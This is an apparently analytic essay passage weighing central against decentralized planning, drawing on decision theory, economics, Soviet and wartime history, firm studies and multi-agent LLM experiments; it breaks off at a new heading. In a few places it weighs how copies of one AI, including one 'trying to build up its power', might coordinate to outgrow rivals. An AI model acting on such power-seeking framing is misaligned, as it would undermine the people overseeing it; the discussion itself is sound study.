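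The thermostats without a wire lost half a point out of 3, far more than this, because the boiler could properly heat only one room at a time. The bound also assumes that the interaction affects only the reward. If one machine's actions change another's later states, small effects can build up over time unless something damps them. In the networks that Shin and colleagues studied, the controllers in between damped these effects.

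Goldman and Zilberstein identify several classes of problem between full independence and the general case. In one, the agents' states and observations are independent and together reveal the whole state, so each agent can ignore its history and act on its current local state and the time. With 10 local states and 10 steps, its policy has 100 entries, whereas a policy that depended on the whole history could have about 11 billion. Finding the best policies for this class is NP-complete, which is still hard but much easier than NEXP.

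Some problems are easier still. If two Mars rovers have to meet at one fixed place, and every move carries the same penalty, each can plan the quickest route alone. With several possible meeting places, they may have to consider changing destination on the way, and planning separately is certain to work only if changing is never worthwhile.

Weak interaction helps a central planner as much as it helps local ones, since a centre can also solve twenty small problems instead of one huge one. If the interactions are strong, leaving decisions to twenty local controllers doesn't make the planning easier. Somebody still has to find twenty policies that work well together, which means solving a Dec-POMDP with the same 10²⁰ joint states.

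### Prices as messages

A planner also needs information that others hold. Economists have asked how much of it people must communicate to reach an efficient allocation of goods, one where nobody can gain without someone else losing. *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices* (Nisan and Segal, 2006) traces this work to Friedrich Hayek's argument that prices summarize local knowledge too extensive to send to a central planner.

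Leonid Hurwicz, and later Kenneth Mount and Stanley Reiter, made that idea precise for "classical" economies, in which goods are divisible and people prefer mixtures to extremes. When someone announces a price for each good and a proposed allocation, each trader checks whether their proposed bundle is the best they can afford at those prices. If everyone accepts, the allocation is efficient, and no trader has had to describe their preferences beyond saying yes.

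The theorists measured communication by the number of real numbers in the announcement. With N traders and L goods, this is N(L − 1), not counting numbers that can be derived from the others. For 1,000 traders and 100 goods, that is 99,000, or 99 per trader. In general, no finite list of numbers could describe even one trader's preferences over all possible bundles. Hurwicz, Mount and Reiter proved that no mechanism can verify an efficient allocation with fewer numbers than the price mechanism uses. James Jordan later showed that the price mechanism is the only one that achieves this minimum and leaves no trader worse off than before.

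The theorem needs a condition that excludes codes in which small errors have large effects. Otherwise, traders could pack several numbers into one. For example, they could send 0.39 and 0.99 as the single number 0.3999 by alternating the digits. But if a tiny error turned this into 0.4000, the receiver would decode it as 0.40 and 0.00.

The result is about how much must be communicated and doesn't specify who announces the prices. A central computer could announce them as well as anyone, but it would be using prices as a compact way to consult traders and would still rely on their knowledge of their own preferences. The theorem also concerns only the checking of an allocation that someone has already found. Finding the right prices may take many rounds of adjustment.

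### When no mechanism is cheap

Prices work less well when goods are indivisible. Suppose Ann values a pair of shoes at 3 and a single shoe at nothing, while Bob values either shoe at 2 and gains nothing from having both. Ann should get the pair. But if each shoe has its own price, Bob will want one unless both prices are at least 2, and the pair then costs Ann at least 4. No prices for single shoes support the right allocation, but a price list that charges 2 for one shoe and 2.5 for the pair does support it.

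In general, such a list needs a price for every possible bundle. L items can form 2ᴸ − 1 bundles, which is over a billion for 30 items. Nisan and Segal prove that any mechanism that always finds the most valuable allocation must also reveal prices that support it. They also prove that, in the worst case, this takes at least as much communication as fully describing one agent's values.

The reason is easiest to see with two agents. Let v(S) be the first agent's value for bundle S. Give the second agent matching values, so that it values any bundle at v(everything) minus v(the rest). If the first agent gets S and the second gets the rest, the total is

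v(S) + v(everything) − v(S) = v(everything),

so every division is equally good. Now take a different set of values w and construct a second pair of agents in the same way. Suppose both pairs exchanged exactly the same messages. Each agent's messages depend only on its own values and on what it has heard, so an agent with values v would also exchange those messages with the partner made for w, and the mechanism would choose the same division.

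For that mixed pair, however, the best division is the one where v(S) − w(S) is largest, and for the opposite mixed pair it is the one where v(S) − w(S) is smallest. The same division can't be best for both unless v and w are identical. Under any protocol, every possible set of values therefore needs its own sequence of messages.

This holds even if the agents are completely truthful, so it applies to copies of one AI with a common goal as much as to rival firms. It also applies to both central planners and markets. The only exception is an agent that already has all the values in one place, and that agent might still have a long calculation to do.

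Accepting an approximate answer doesn't always reduce the communication needed. With two bidders, auctioning all the items as one bundle guarantees at least half the maximum value. With 40 items, any mechanism that guarantees more than half must transmit at least 138 billion bits in the worst case, which Nisan and Segal translate into 164 years of continuous typing. They also show that for some probability distributions of values, even the average communication needed to beat the single-bundle auction grows exponentially with the number of items, though they don't claim those distributions are realistic.

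A computer could send 138 billion bits over a gigabit-per-second link in a little over two minutes. But for 100 items the minimum is about 10²⁹ bits, which would take over 3 million years at a million gigabits per second. Each additional item roughly doubles that minimum, so a link a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more items in the same time.

The problem is much easier if the planner knows something about the values in advance. If the items are substitutes in the economists' strict sense, in which no item makes another more valuable, one price per item is enough. If the items are identical, the agents can come within any chosen percentage of the maximum by exchanging a number of bits that grows only logarithmically with L.

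In an intermediate case, each extra item adds less value the more an agent already has. With 40 items and two agents, finding the exact optimum can still require the agents to report 138 billion numbers. A simpler procedure gives out the items one at a time, each to the agent who reports the larger gain from it. This requires 80 numbers and guarantees at least half the maximum total value.

### Hierarchies of processors

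Once the reports exist, somebody has to combine them. Radner (1993), in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, models the managers of a firm as processors of limited capacity and asks how quickly they can do this. If the task is to add up N numbers and a manager can add one number to a running total per step, a manager working alone needs N steps, or a million steps for a million reports.

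Radner's fastest arrangement for P managers, which Schulte and Grüner (2003), in *Speed and Quality of Collective Decision Making, I*, set out, starts by giving each manager an equal share of the reports. After N/P steps every manager has one subtotal. The managers then form pairs, and one member of each pair adds the other's subtotal to its own. Those who still have subtotals pair up again, and so on until one total remains. Each round halves the number of subtotals, so there are log₂ P rounds and the whole task takes

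N/P + log₂ P steps.

A thousand managers can total a million reports in about 1,010 steps, 1,000 for the subtotals and about 10 for combining them in pairs. That is about 990 times as fast as one manager. Half a million managers would need about 21 steps (2 + 19), and adding more would bring no real improvement, because combining a million numbers two at a time takes about 20 rounds however many managers there are.

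A flat organization, in which everyone reports directly to one boss, is slower. The managers under the boss take N/(P − 1) steps to compute subtotals, and the boss takes another P − 1 steps to add them. The total is smallest, at 2,000 steps, with about a thousand managers, because adding managers shortens the first stage but lengthens the second.

Schulte and Grüner add mistakes to the model. Their managers look for the best project by comparing two at a time, and sometimes discard the better one. Suppose there are 1,024 projects and each comparison is right 90% of the time. If one manager goes through the whole list, keeping the apparent winner each time, the best project will probably face hundreds of challengers, and its chance of beating them all is under 1%. If 512 managers hold a knockout tournament instead, the best project has to win only 10 comparisons, and its chance rises to 35%.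 Schulte and Grüner prove that Radner's hierarchy is more likely to pick the best project than either of the two hierarchies they compare it with, both of which are more regular.

These hierarchies spread out the work, but they are still centralized in the sense that matters for control, since a single decision at the top draws on all the reports. One agent can therefore exceed the limits of one processor. An AI that runs on a thousand processors can combine reports about as fast as a thousand cooperating firms with the same machines. This speed-up works for sums, maximums and other operations that can be done in any grouping, but much of planning doesn't consist of such operations.

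A hierarchy that has to keep up with changing data has a further difficulty, because a manager can't look at new data while processing a subordinate's report. Van Zandt and Radner (1999), in *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale*, identify two advantages of size (spreading different risks, and sharing information and costs) and one disadvantage, that processing delays crowd out recent information. Whether the advantages outweigh the disadvantage depends on the case. The paper finds that delay doesn't inevitably make large organizations less efficient.

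### Good plans and best plans

Worst-case results describe the hardest problems of a given size, which theorists often construct on purpose. These problems can be unrealistic. For example, a factory is unlikely to reward its machines for agreeing on the tiles of a trillion-square floor. The results don't show how often hard cases come up in practice, or how much worse a quickly found policy is than the best one.

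The loss can sometimes be made arbitrarily small. Planning for an unlimited future is undecidable for both a team and a single agent, meaning no algorithm can always find the exact optimum. But when later rewards count for less than earlier ones, the method of Bernstein, Amato and their co-authors comes within any chosen distance of the optimum in finite time. Similarly, in combinatorial auctions, where people bid on bundles of items, choosing the winning bids is NP-complete, but Nisan and Segal report that by 2006 software could do it exactly for hundreds of items and almost optimally for thousands.

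Teams can also use simple rules for deciding when to talk. A program called STEAM has an agent announce that a goal has been reached if

(chance that the others don't know) × (loss if they don't) > (cost of the message).

If the chance is 0.2, the loss 50 and the cost 3, the agent sends the message, because the expected loss of 10 is more than 3. Applying this rule takes almost no time, but working out exactly whether the message is worth sending can take time that grows exponentially with the number of steps.

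But Goldman and Zilberstein cite a proof that even finding a nearly optimal policy for a team can be NEXP-hard in the worst case. Whether a particular planner can find a good policy quickly therefore depends mostly on the structure of its problem, and can't be determined from the complexity class alone. In a contest, a plan also only has to be better than the opponents' plans, which are probably not optimal either.

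Faster computers let a planner coordinate more machines, but they do the same for any rival who buys them. A planner that can handle a billion joint states can plan jointly for nine machines with ten states each. With a thousand times the speed and memory, it can plan jointly for twelve.

The planner also has to respond to its rival's moves. *Structure and Returns to Scale of Realtime Hierarchical Resource Allocation* finds that when the environment changes faster, the best hierarchies become smaller and leave more decisions to their lower levels, while faster processing has the opposite effect. If everyone's processors speed up together, rivals also move faster, so the two effects oppose each other and the best organization may not become any more centralized. If an AI had a thousandfold speed advantage that rivals couldn't match, it could add up reports a thousand times as fast as they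 could, but it could include only three more machines in a joint plan.

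## Evidence from economies and firms

Governments and large companies have tried central planning on a far bigger scale than any model covers. Their record is harder to interpret than a theorem, because a country that changes how it plans usually changes its politics, property laws and managers' pay at the same time. But the record gives some idea of which limits planners ran into.

### The socialist calculation debate

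In 1920, before there was much evidence about central planning, Ludwig von Mises argued that a socialist state could not allocate resources efficiently. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) summarizes his argument that machines and factories can have no genuine market prices if nobody owns them privately. Without those prices, a planner could not tell whether a tonne of steel was worth more in a railway or in a tractor.

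Oskar Lange replied in 1936 that a planning board could find the right prices by trial and error. The board announces a price for every good. The managers of state factories take these prices as given, choose the cheapest combination of inputs, and expand output until one more unit would cost as much to make as it sells for. If users then ask for 120 tonnes of steel and the factories offer only 100, the board raises the price. If steel piles up, the board lowers the price. The board needs to know only whether each good is in shortage or surplus, and the factories can choose their own methods.

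In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argues against central planning on the grounds that planners can't collect all the knowledge they would need. He accepts that a body of experts might be best placed to collect scientific knowledge. But many economic decisions depend on "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as where a machine is standing idle or which ship is sailing half empty. These facts change from day to day, and statistics leave them out because they lump together items that differ in quality and location. Hayek concludes that people on the spot must make the decisions, and that they can learn what they need to know about the rest of the economy from prices. If tin becomes scarce, its users see a higher price and use less, without needing to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for tin.

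Hayek calls it "just conceptually possible" for a single mind with all the information to reach the same solution, but adds that such a mind would still need something like prices to keep track of what was scarce. He therefore objects to the comparison result's assumption that all the information can reach the centre, not to the result itself.

We need to separate two kinds of difficulty in the historical record. In a *knowledge problem*, the planner lacks facts that others have, even if everyone wants the plan to succeed. An *incentive problem* arises because some people have other aims, so it would disappear if everyone wanted the plan to succeed. Economists call the most common kind a principal-agent problem, in which someone acts on another's behalf but has different aims and knows things the other doesn't. Copies of one AI with the same goal could have knowledge problems without incentive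 problems, so evidence of bad incentives in human organizations may not apply to them.

### Soviet material balances

The Soviet Union planned most of its economy for about six decades. Its planning committee, Gosplan, worked mainly with quantities. For each important product, the staff drew up a *material balance*, with expected production, stocks and imports on one side and all the planned uses on the other, and adjusted the figures until the two sides matched. They did not use Lange's method of adjusting prices by trial and error. Most industrial prices stayed the same for years at a time, so the Soviet record gives little evidence about whether his method would have worked.

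Every adjustment to one balance upset others. Suppose a tonne of steel takes 0.6 tonnes of coal to make, and a tonne of coal takes 0.2 tonnes of steel. The government wants another 100 tonnes of steel. That takes 60 tonnes of coal, which take 12 tonnes of steel, which take another 7.2 tonnes of coal, and so on. In total, the planners need to order 113.6 tonnes of steel and 68.2 tonnes of coal. If they stop after the first step and order 100 tonnes of steel and 60 of coal, the mines use up 12 tonnes of the steel and the government gets only 88.

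By the 1970s Gosplan was drawing up about 2,000 balances, and its staff could not follow such chains very far. They often closed a gap by ordering factories to use less material or by letting low-priority users, usually consumers, go short.

The arithmetic would no longer be an obstacle. Solving 2,000 equations of this kind takes about five billion operations, which a laptop can do in about a second. The late Soviet economy is commonly estimated to have had 12 million products. Solving the equations for that many would take about 10²¹ operations, or 20 minutes on a computer that performs 10¹⁸ a second. The resulting plan would match supplies to uses, but the calculation wouldn't determine whether those uses are the best ones, which is the question Mises raised.

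The figures that went into the balances were a worse problem. Only people at the steelworks knew how much coal it needed. Its manager received a bonus for meeting the target, and a good result this year meant a higher target next year, so the manager had reason to overstate the need for coal and hide spare capacity. Managers also met targets in ways that nobody wanted, such as making sheet steel too thick when the target was in tonnes and too thin when it was in square metres.

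These are mostly incentive problems, since a manager who wanted the plan to succeed would have reported honestly and asked users what thickness they needed. But there was also a knowledge problem, because even an honest manager would have had to find out what thousands of users wanted, and the plan had no room for that much detail. Factories employed "pushers", who travelled to barter for supplies that the plan had failed to deliver. Hayek had described ordinary business similarly, saying that goods keep flowing because somebody steps in at once when a supplier fails.

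By Western estimates, Soviet output grew by more than 5% a year in the 1950s but only about 2% a year in the early 1980s. The early growth is hard to reconcile with the view that central planning can't work at all. But poor countries can grow fast for a while by moving workers from farms to factories, and growth usually slows afterward under any system. The Soviet Union also had a very large military budget, and for much of its history its officials had reason to fear reporting bad news.

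Germany offers a closer comparison, because its two halves had shared one economy until 1945. By 1990, output per worker in the East was probably less than half that in the West. But central planning was only one difference between them. East Germany had also paid heavy reparations, lost many skilled workers before it closed the border, and abolished most private ownership and competition. The gap is strong evidence against the system as a whole, but nobody can tell from it how much central planning contributed.

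### Wartime production

During the Second World War the United States, a market economy, put much of its industry under central direction. It built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944. At first the government gave priority ratings to urgent orders, but the services handed out so many top ratings that the ratings soon meant little. From 1943 the Controlled Materials Plan rationed steel, copper and aluminium. The War Production Board divided each metal among the Army, the Navy and a few other agencies, which divided their shares among contractors. Since nobody could build much without these metals, the board could steer the economy by setting a few numbers and leave firms to design engines and buy screws.

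War makes planning easier because it reduces the number of goals. Hayek argued that only individuals know how important their various ends are to them, but a government that has decided it wants bombers doesn't need to ask them. It also doesn't count what its citizens give up, so the production figures look better than a full account would.

American wartime planning is weak evidence about planning a peacetime economy. Around one American worker in seven was unemployed in 1940, so output could rise a long way without much skill in planning. The contractors were private firms that still made profits, most people wanted to win the war, and the effort lasted only a few years. The case is better evidence about an organization with few aims whose members share them, and an AI trying to build up its power might be such an organization.

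### Planning inside firms

Large companies also plan centrally. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe the cookie chain Mrs. Fields, where headquarters in the 1980s used a computer system to tell each store when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. In 1987 Walmart began to connect its stores to headquarters by satellite, which let headquarters see the sales of each item as they happened. Central managers decided what each store would stock and how much. Much of what Hayek's shopkeeper would have known, such as which ice cream sold well locally, had become data that a distant office could use.

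Retailing has also become much more concentrated. According to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, the four largest American retailers had less than 15% of the market in the 1970s and have over 40% today. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of all retail spending in 1982 and about a quarter in 2017. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig reasonably treat these figures as consistent with more central decision-making, but the figures measure firm size, and a large firm can still leave most decisions to its branches.

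Walmart is also a selected example. It is famous because it succeeded, while most chains whose headquarters planned badly have disappeared. An economy with only one planner has no such process for removing bad planners. Firms also rely on the markets around them. Walmart buys its goods at market prices and can see from its sales what customers will pay, so its planners never face the problem that Mises described. Walmart's success shows that a central planner can handle an enormous amount of local detail, but it doesn't show that one could do so without outside prices.

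### Firms in a crisis

Companies have disagreed about whether to centralize control when conditions change fast. In the recession of 1920–21, one senior manager at the chemical company DuPont called for a "dictator" with full authority to deal with the crisis, while another wanted to give more power to the heads of the product lines. DuPont gave the product heads more power and recovered, but a single case is weak evidence.

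*Turbulence, Firm Decentralization, and Growth in Bad Times* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2021) studied the same question with data from the recession of 2008–09. In 2006, interviewers had asked plant managers at medium-sized manufacturers in ten countries how much they could invest without permission from headquarters, and who decided on hiring, marketing and new products. The interviewers didn't know how the firms were performing, and the managers didn't know their answers were being scored. Aghion and colleagues combined the scores with later sales figures for 1,330 firms. They also used a census survey with similar questions to study about 8,800 American plants.

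In industries where exports fell, sales shrank by 8.2% a year at decentralized firms and by 11.8% at centralized ones. At these rates, a decentralized firm would lose about 23% of its sales in three years and a centralized one about 31%. In industries where exports didn't fall, there was almost no difference. The American plants showed a gap of about the same size, which wasn't there before the crisis and disappeared about five years after the crisis began.

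In theory a crisis could have favoured either kind of firm. In the paper's model, a plant manager chooses a project and headquarters may overrule the choice. Centralization then changes the firm's profit by

P × (chance that the manager prefers the wrong project) × (loss if so) − (cost of monitoring),

where P is the chance that headquarters can tell from early results which project the manager chose. Suppose the manager prefers the wrong project 30% of the time, the loss is 10, and monitoring costs 2. In calm times P might be 1, and centralization gains 3 − 2 = 1. If turbulence makes results so noisy that P falls to 0.4, centralization loses 0.8. But a crisis may also put more at stake, for instance because a manager resists closing a failing project. If the possible loss doubles to 20, centralization is ahead again, by 0.4.

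Turbulence appears from the data to have mattered more. Decentralization helped mainly in industries where demand fell and firms were also adding and dropping products at an unusually high rate. Hayek would have predicted this, since he thought economic problems arise only when something changes.

Firms choose how much to decentralize, so the decentralized ones may have had some other advantage. Aghion and colleagues controlled for many characteristics of firms and industries and compared plants within the same company, and the result held up. A hidden difference could still explain it, but that difference would have to help only during the crisis and only in the industries that suffered most. In an earlier version, Aghion and colleagues estimated that differences in decentralization explained about 15% of the variation in countries' growth after the crisis. That figure is less certain because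 countries differ in many other ways.

The study compares firms that each had a headquarters and one set of owners, so it is about where in an organization people should make decisions. Aghion and colleagues also state that decentralization isn't always best. The headquarters consisted of people with limited time to read reports, and an AI that could follow every plant closely might have had a higher P.

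### Biased reports

*When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008) shows that when managers slant their reports, a firm doesn't always need a strong headquarters, even if its divisions have to work closely together.

In their model, a firm has two divisions, which might design the same car for two countries. Each manager knows the local conditions, θ₁ or θ₂, which vary randomly around zero. The profit of division 1 is

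−(d₁ − θ₁)² − c(d₁ − d₂)²,

where d₁ and d₂ are the two designs. The first term is the loss from a design that doesn't suit local buyers, and the second is the loss from having two different designs. The number c measures how important coordination is. Headquarters wants the highest total profit. Each manager puts a weight w on their own division and 1 − w on the other, with w between one half and 1.

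Suppose c is 1, θ₁ is 10, and headquarters expects θ₂ to be 0. If headquarters knows θ₁, it compromises on designs of 6 and 4. A manager who cares only about division 1 would rather it believed θ₁ was 15, because it would then choose 9 and 6. Headquarters knows this, so it doesn't fully trust the manager's reports. In equilibrium the manager can only communicate roughly where θ₁ lies, and the message becomes vaguer as conditions become more extreme.

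If the managers make the decisions themselves, each knows their own conditions exactly but has to guess what the other will do. They also exaggerate to each other. When coordination becomes more important, they have more reason to listen to each other, so their messages become more accurate. However, they exaggerate more to headquarters because they expect it to force a compromise.

The paper's formulas allow us to compare the losses. They are given here as a fraction of the total variance of local conditions.

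| Importance of coordination, c | Weight on own division, w | Fully informed headquarters | Headquarters with biased reports | Managers decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.143 | 0.166 | 0.158 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.400 | 0.421 | 0.420 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.400 | 0.460 | 0.500 |

Alonso and colleagues prove that decentralization is better for every positive c if w is between 1/2 and 17/28 (about 0.61). When w is higher, meaning managers are more selfish, centralization is often better once coordination matters enough (a large enough c), as in the last row.

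The result is surprising, but the advantage of decentralizing can be tiny. At w = 0.6 and c = 1, it is less than half a percent of the loss. If c rises to 10, both losses are about 0.5135 and differ by less than 0.0001. So the model gives good reason to doubt that coordination always requires a centre, but little reason to expect large gains from removing one.

It also depends on two assumptions that an AI might not satisfy. The first is that the parties have different goals. When everyone has the same goal (w = one half), reports are honest and both arrangements perform as well as a fully informed headquarters. This would apply to copies of one AI if their goals really were identical. The second is that headquarters can't commit in advance to how it will use the reports. Alonso and colleagues note that centralization is always at least as good in models where headquarters can commit.

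### Independent screening

Organizations also have to cope with honest mistakes. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compare two ways of choosing projects when the people judging them are sometimes wrong. In a *hierarchy*, every level must approve a project, while in a *polyarchy*, such as a market with several investors, any one evaluator can approve it.

*Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985) gives the formulas for two judges who each independently accept a project with probability p. A hierarchy, in which both must accept, approves the project with probability p². A polyarchy, in which either can accept, approves it with probability p(2 − p). If each judge accepts 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones, the hierarchy approves 64% of good projects and 9% of bad ones, while the polyarchy approves 96% of good projects and 51% of bad ones.

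| | Good projects accepted | Bad projects accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 80% | 30% |
| Hierarchy of two | 64% | 9% |
| Polyarchy of two | 96% | 51% |

If half the projects are good, and a good one gains as much as a bad one loses, the hierarchy does better, with an average gain of 0.275 per project against the polyarchy's 0.225. If a good project gains three times as much as a bad one loses, the polyarchy does better, with 1.185 against 0.915. Many independent investors are therefore better for a field where most ideas fail but lose little, and a few are hugely valuable. Requiring several approvals is better if one bad project could ruin everyone.

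A single agent could use either rule internally, by letting any one of its copies approve a project or by requiring two to agree. But the formulas assume that judges make mistakes independently, and identical copies with the same data would tend to make the same mistakes. If their judgments always matched, two copies would accept the same projects as one, and both rules would yield 0.25 per project in the first example. To benefit from a second judge, an AI would have to give its copies different data, training or methods, which separate firms usually have already.

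### Whether AI changes the balance

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI weakens Hayek's case in two ways. It turns local knowledge into something a firm can store and copy, by learning from sensors, transcripts and the behaviour of skilled workers. It also lets a centre process more information. They include both changes in a model of a headquarters and local managers. In the model, whoever owns an asset, such as a shop, has a stronger reason to put effort into it.

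If managers can't pass on their knowledge, the model always favours local ownership. A shop is useless to headquarters without the manager's knowledge, so owning it adds nothing to headquarters' incentives and only weakens the manager's. If the knowledge can move, central ownership is better whenever

M > (N/K) × (1 + a(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

Here M is the factor by which joint direction raises the value of effort, a is the share of that effort's value that a manager could realize without headquarters, and K is the number of shops whose information headquarters can process. With 100 shops and a = 0.2, M has to exceed 12 if K = 10, but only 1.2 (a 20% gain from coordination) if K = 100.

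The formula shows how processing capacity could determine whether central or local control works better, but it also depends partly on incentives. Local ownership works better in the first case because a manager who owns the shop has a fallback if negotiations with headquarters fail, and so works harder, but an AI manager might work as hard without that reward.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention several forces that work against centralization. Some knowledge concerns rare situations with little data, and some preferences are too personal for a model to predict well. The law may require local decisions. AI agents might also make the world more complicated, so that a centre with better machines has more events to keep up with. Technology that gives headquarters access to a shopkeeper's knowledge can also give the shopkeeper access to information held at headquarters. They still expect much more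 centralization on balance, mainly because of the gains from coordination. Their evidence so far comes from older information technology.

A different argument concerns the principal-agent problems that badly damaged Soviet planning. As firms grow, their coordination costs eventually rise faster than the gains from size, and many of those costs arise because employees have their own aims. They hide mistakes, compete for promotion and ask for bigger budgets than they need. Copies of one AI with the same values could ask each other for information and believe the answers. A company staffed by such copies could grow far larger than any present firm, and a country that ran its whole economy this way might outgrow its rivals.

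One objection is that much of the difficulty in large organizations does not come from selfishness. Employees who want the company to succeed may still not understand its plan, because it is huge and each of them sees only a small part. AI copies with different data and skills would have the same trouble, as did the two thermostats with no wire between them.

But this objection doesn't show that the copies would do worse than separate firms. They could organize themselves into divisions that run like independent companies, trade with each other at prices that reflect true costs, and combine their plans only where it clearly helps. They might lose competition, though. A division can keep its own accounts and close if it makes losses, but if it is the only supplier of something, nobody can see how well a rival would have done. The argument also assumes that the copies' values stay the same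 as they learn different things, and it applies only to the AI part of an economy, because human workers and customers would still have reasons to mislead the centre.

Genewein and colleagues also argue that people exchange information slowly, which is one reason large organizations need many layers of managers. AI systems can exchange far more, so a central planner could deal directly with many more subordinates. If each manager can supervise 10 people, an organization of a million needs six layers below the top, but if each can supervise 1,000, it needs only two. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive might be able to talk to every employee in a fairly literal sense.

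An AI chief executive could talk to every employee more easily than it could combine what they said. According to figures from Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, the largest models in 2025 could take in about two thousand pages at once. One page from each of a million employees would be 500 times that much. If the AI held a million conversations through separate copies of itself, it would still need to combine the results, which would partly recreate the layers of management inside the AI. Those layers would probably work much faster than human ones, and they would lose less information on the way up if the copies reported honestly.

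Genewein and colleagues also describe economies of AI agents that coordinate through auctions and prices. They think the useful question is which form of organization suits which situation, and they don't conclude that central planning will win.

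## Experiments with teams of AI agents

Researchers can rerun a task with the same AI agents organized differently, which historians can't do with the people in the Soviet economy. An agent here is a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a web search or a file editor and reading the results. A researcher can start several copies of one model, give them the same goal, and change only how they exchange information.

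### Five arrangements of the same models

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement of agents. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). They tried to keep the prompts, tools and computing budget the same for every arrangement.

In the simplest arrangement, a single agent does the whole task. In an *independent* team, several agents work alone and a program joins their answers without comparing them. A *centralized* team has an orchestrator, an agent that divides the task, assigns the parts and checks the results. In a *decentralized* team, all the agents debate with one another. A *hybrid* team has an orchestrator but also allows some direct messages between the other agents.

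Control theorists would use these names differently. Their term "centralized control" fits the single agent better than the orchestrator, which has only the information the workers report.

The last two columns of the table show how much better or worse the teams did relative to the single agent. For example, +80.8% on Finance Agent means the success rate rose from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Single agent | Independent team | Centralized team |
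|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Junior analyst's work | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts across websites | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line jobs | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |
| Workbench | Office tasks with many tools | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |

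Financial analysis is easy to divide. One agent could read the news while another read company filings and a third looked at operations. The orchestrator then combined their findings. A single agent had to do these tasks one at a time and covered less material.

On PlanCraft, where each step depends on the one before, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by between 39% and 70%. A single agent can make a stone wall in three steps, by looking up the recipe, putting the blocks in the grid and crafting. A centralized team split this task among three agents, but only the third did work that needed a separate agent. The first researched the recipe, and the second checked the inventory, which every agent could already see.

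These gains and losses nearly cancel out. Across all six benchmarks, decentralized teams succeeded on 47.7% of tasks, single agents on 46.6% and centralized teams on 46.3%.

Kim and colleagues found that adding agents rarely helped once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. This rule held for 94% of the combinations they checked on SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench. Part of the pattern is arithmetic, since an agent that already succeeds 56.8% of the time can't improve by 80.8%. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, the version published in 2026, presents the threshold as a practical rule for choosing an arrangement, not as a universal law.

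The researchers also estimated from the agents' transcripts how far errors spread and created extra work. Compared with a single agent, the figure was 17.2 times as high for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralized ones, 5.1 for hybrids and 4.4 for centralized teams, where the orchestrator could catch mistakes before they reached the final answer. Failure rates differed much less. Independent teams failed on 63% of tasks and single agents on 53%, a ratio of about 1.2. Independent teams were also a weak baseline, because no agent compared the answers and the teams didn't even take a vote.

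The paper's formula for predicting performance has 20 coefficients. On combinations left out of the fitting, it explained about 37% of the variation (R² = 0.373). A simpler formula, using only the model's general ability and the numbers of tools and agents, explained 36%, so the detailed measures of coordination added very little. The full formula was better at ranking, and picked the best arrangement in 87% of the held-out cases. It is therefore more useful for choosing an arrangement for a familiar kind of task than for predicting how well any arrangement will do on a new one.

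### What messages leave out

A single agent can see the whole history of a task at every step, while members of a team must rely on compressed messages for what their teammates have learned. Kim and colleagues think this loss of information, along with the effort of writing and reading the messages, explains much of the disadvantage of teamwork.

In their experiments, each trial had an average reasoning budget of 4,800 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). A single agent took 7.2 turns per task, which left about 670 tokens per turn, while a centralized team took 27.7 turns, which left about 170.

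However, the budgets may not have been equal. The paper also reports that single agents had about three times as many successes per token as centralized teams, although their success rates were almost the same. The teams presumably used about three times as many tokens overall, which would mean that the budgets were matched on only some of those tokens and that the comparison favored the teams.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, prove a version of the comparison result for messages. If C is everything a single agent has in view, and M is the messages that the members of a team write on the basis of C, then

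lowest error with C ≤ lowest error with M.

The proof assumes that the agent makes the best possible use of C, but real language models often overlook facts in a long text. Suppose a question depends on four facts in a long document. A single agent that finds each fact with probability 0.8 finds all four 41% of the time. If four agents each read a quarter of the document, find their fact with probability 0.95 and report it correctly with probability 0.95, the team gets all four facts 66% of the time. The single agent could do better than the team on a short document. If it finds each fact with probability 0.98, it finds all four 92% of the time. If the team's agents each find their fact with probability 0.99 but still report it correctly with probability 0.95, the team gets all four 78% of the time.

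The proof also assumes that the team has no information beyond C. In the financial tasks, team members opened documents that a single agent might never have reached.

Tran and Kiela tested four models on questions that require several facts in sequence, such as the birthplace of a film's director. They compared a single agent with five kinds of team, all with the same limit on reasoning tokens. With 500 tokens, the single agent answered 39.0% of questions correctly on average, a pair of debaters 38.0%, and a chain of agents that each took one step 37.6%. The teams did better with 100 tokens, but that is too few for a model to reason usefully. At every limit above 100 tokens, the single agent was either the best or too close to the best to distinguish. The differences are small, and the tests used questions that one agent can take in all at once.

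The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* describes a system in which agents bid for the chance to act and gain or lose virtual money according to how much they contribute. In several tasks, groups of limited agents did better than a more powerful AI system working alone, and no orchestrator assigned their roles. The result fits Hayek's view that markets can coordinate activity without central direction, but the researchers designed the market and gave all the agents their task.

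Communication between agents may also become more efficient. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) points out that many teams rely on elaborate instructions to models that nobody has trained to cooperate. Kim and colleagues add that models might one day exchange their internal states without first turning them into words.

### Very large teams

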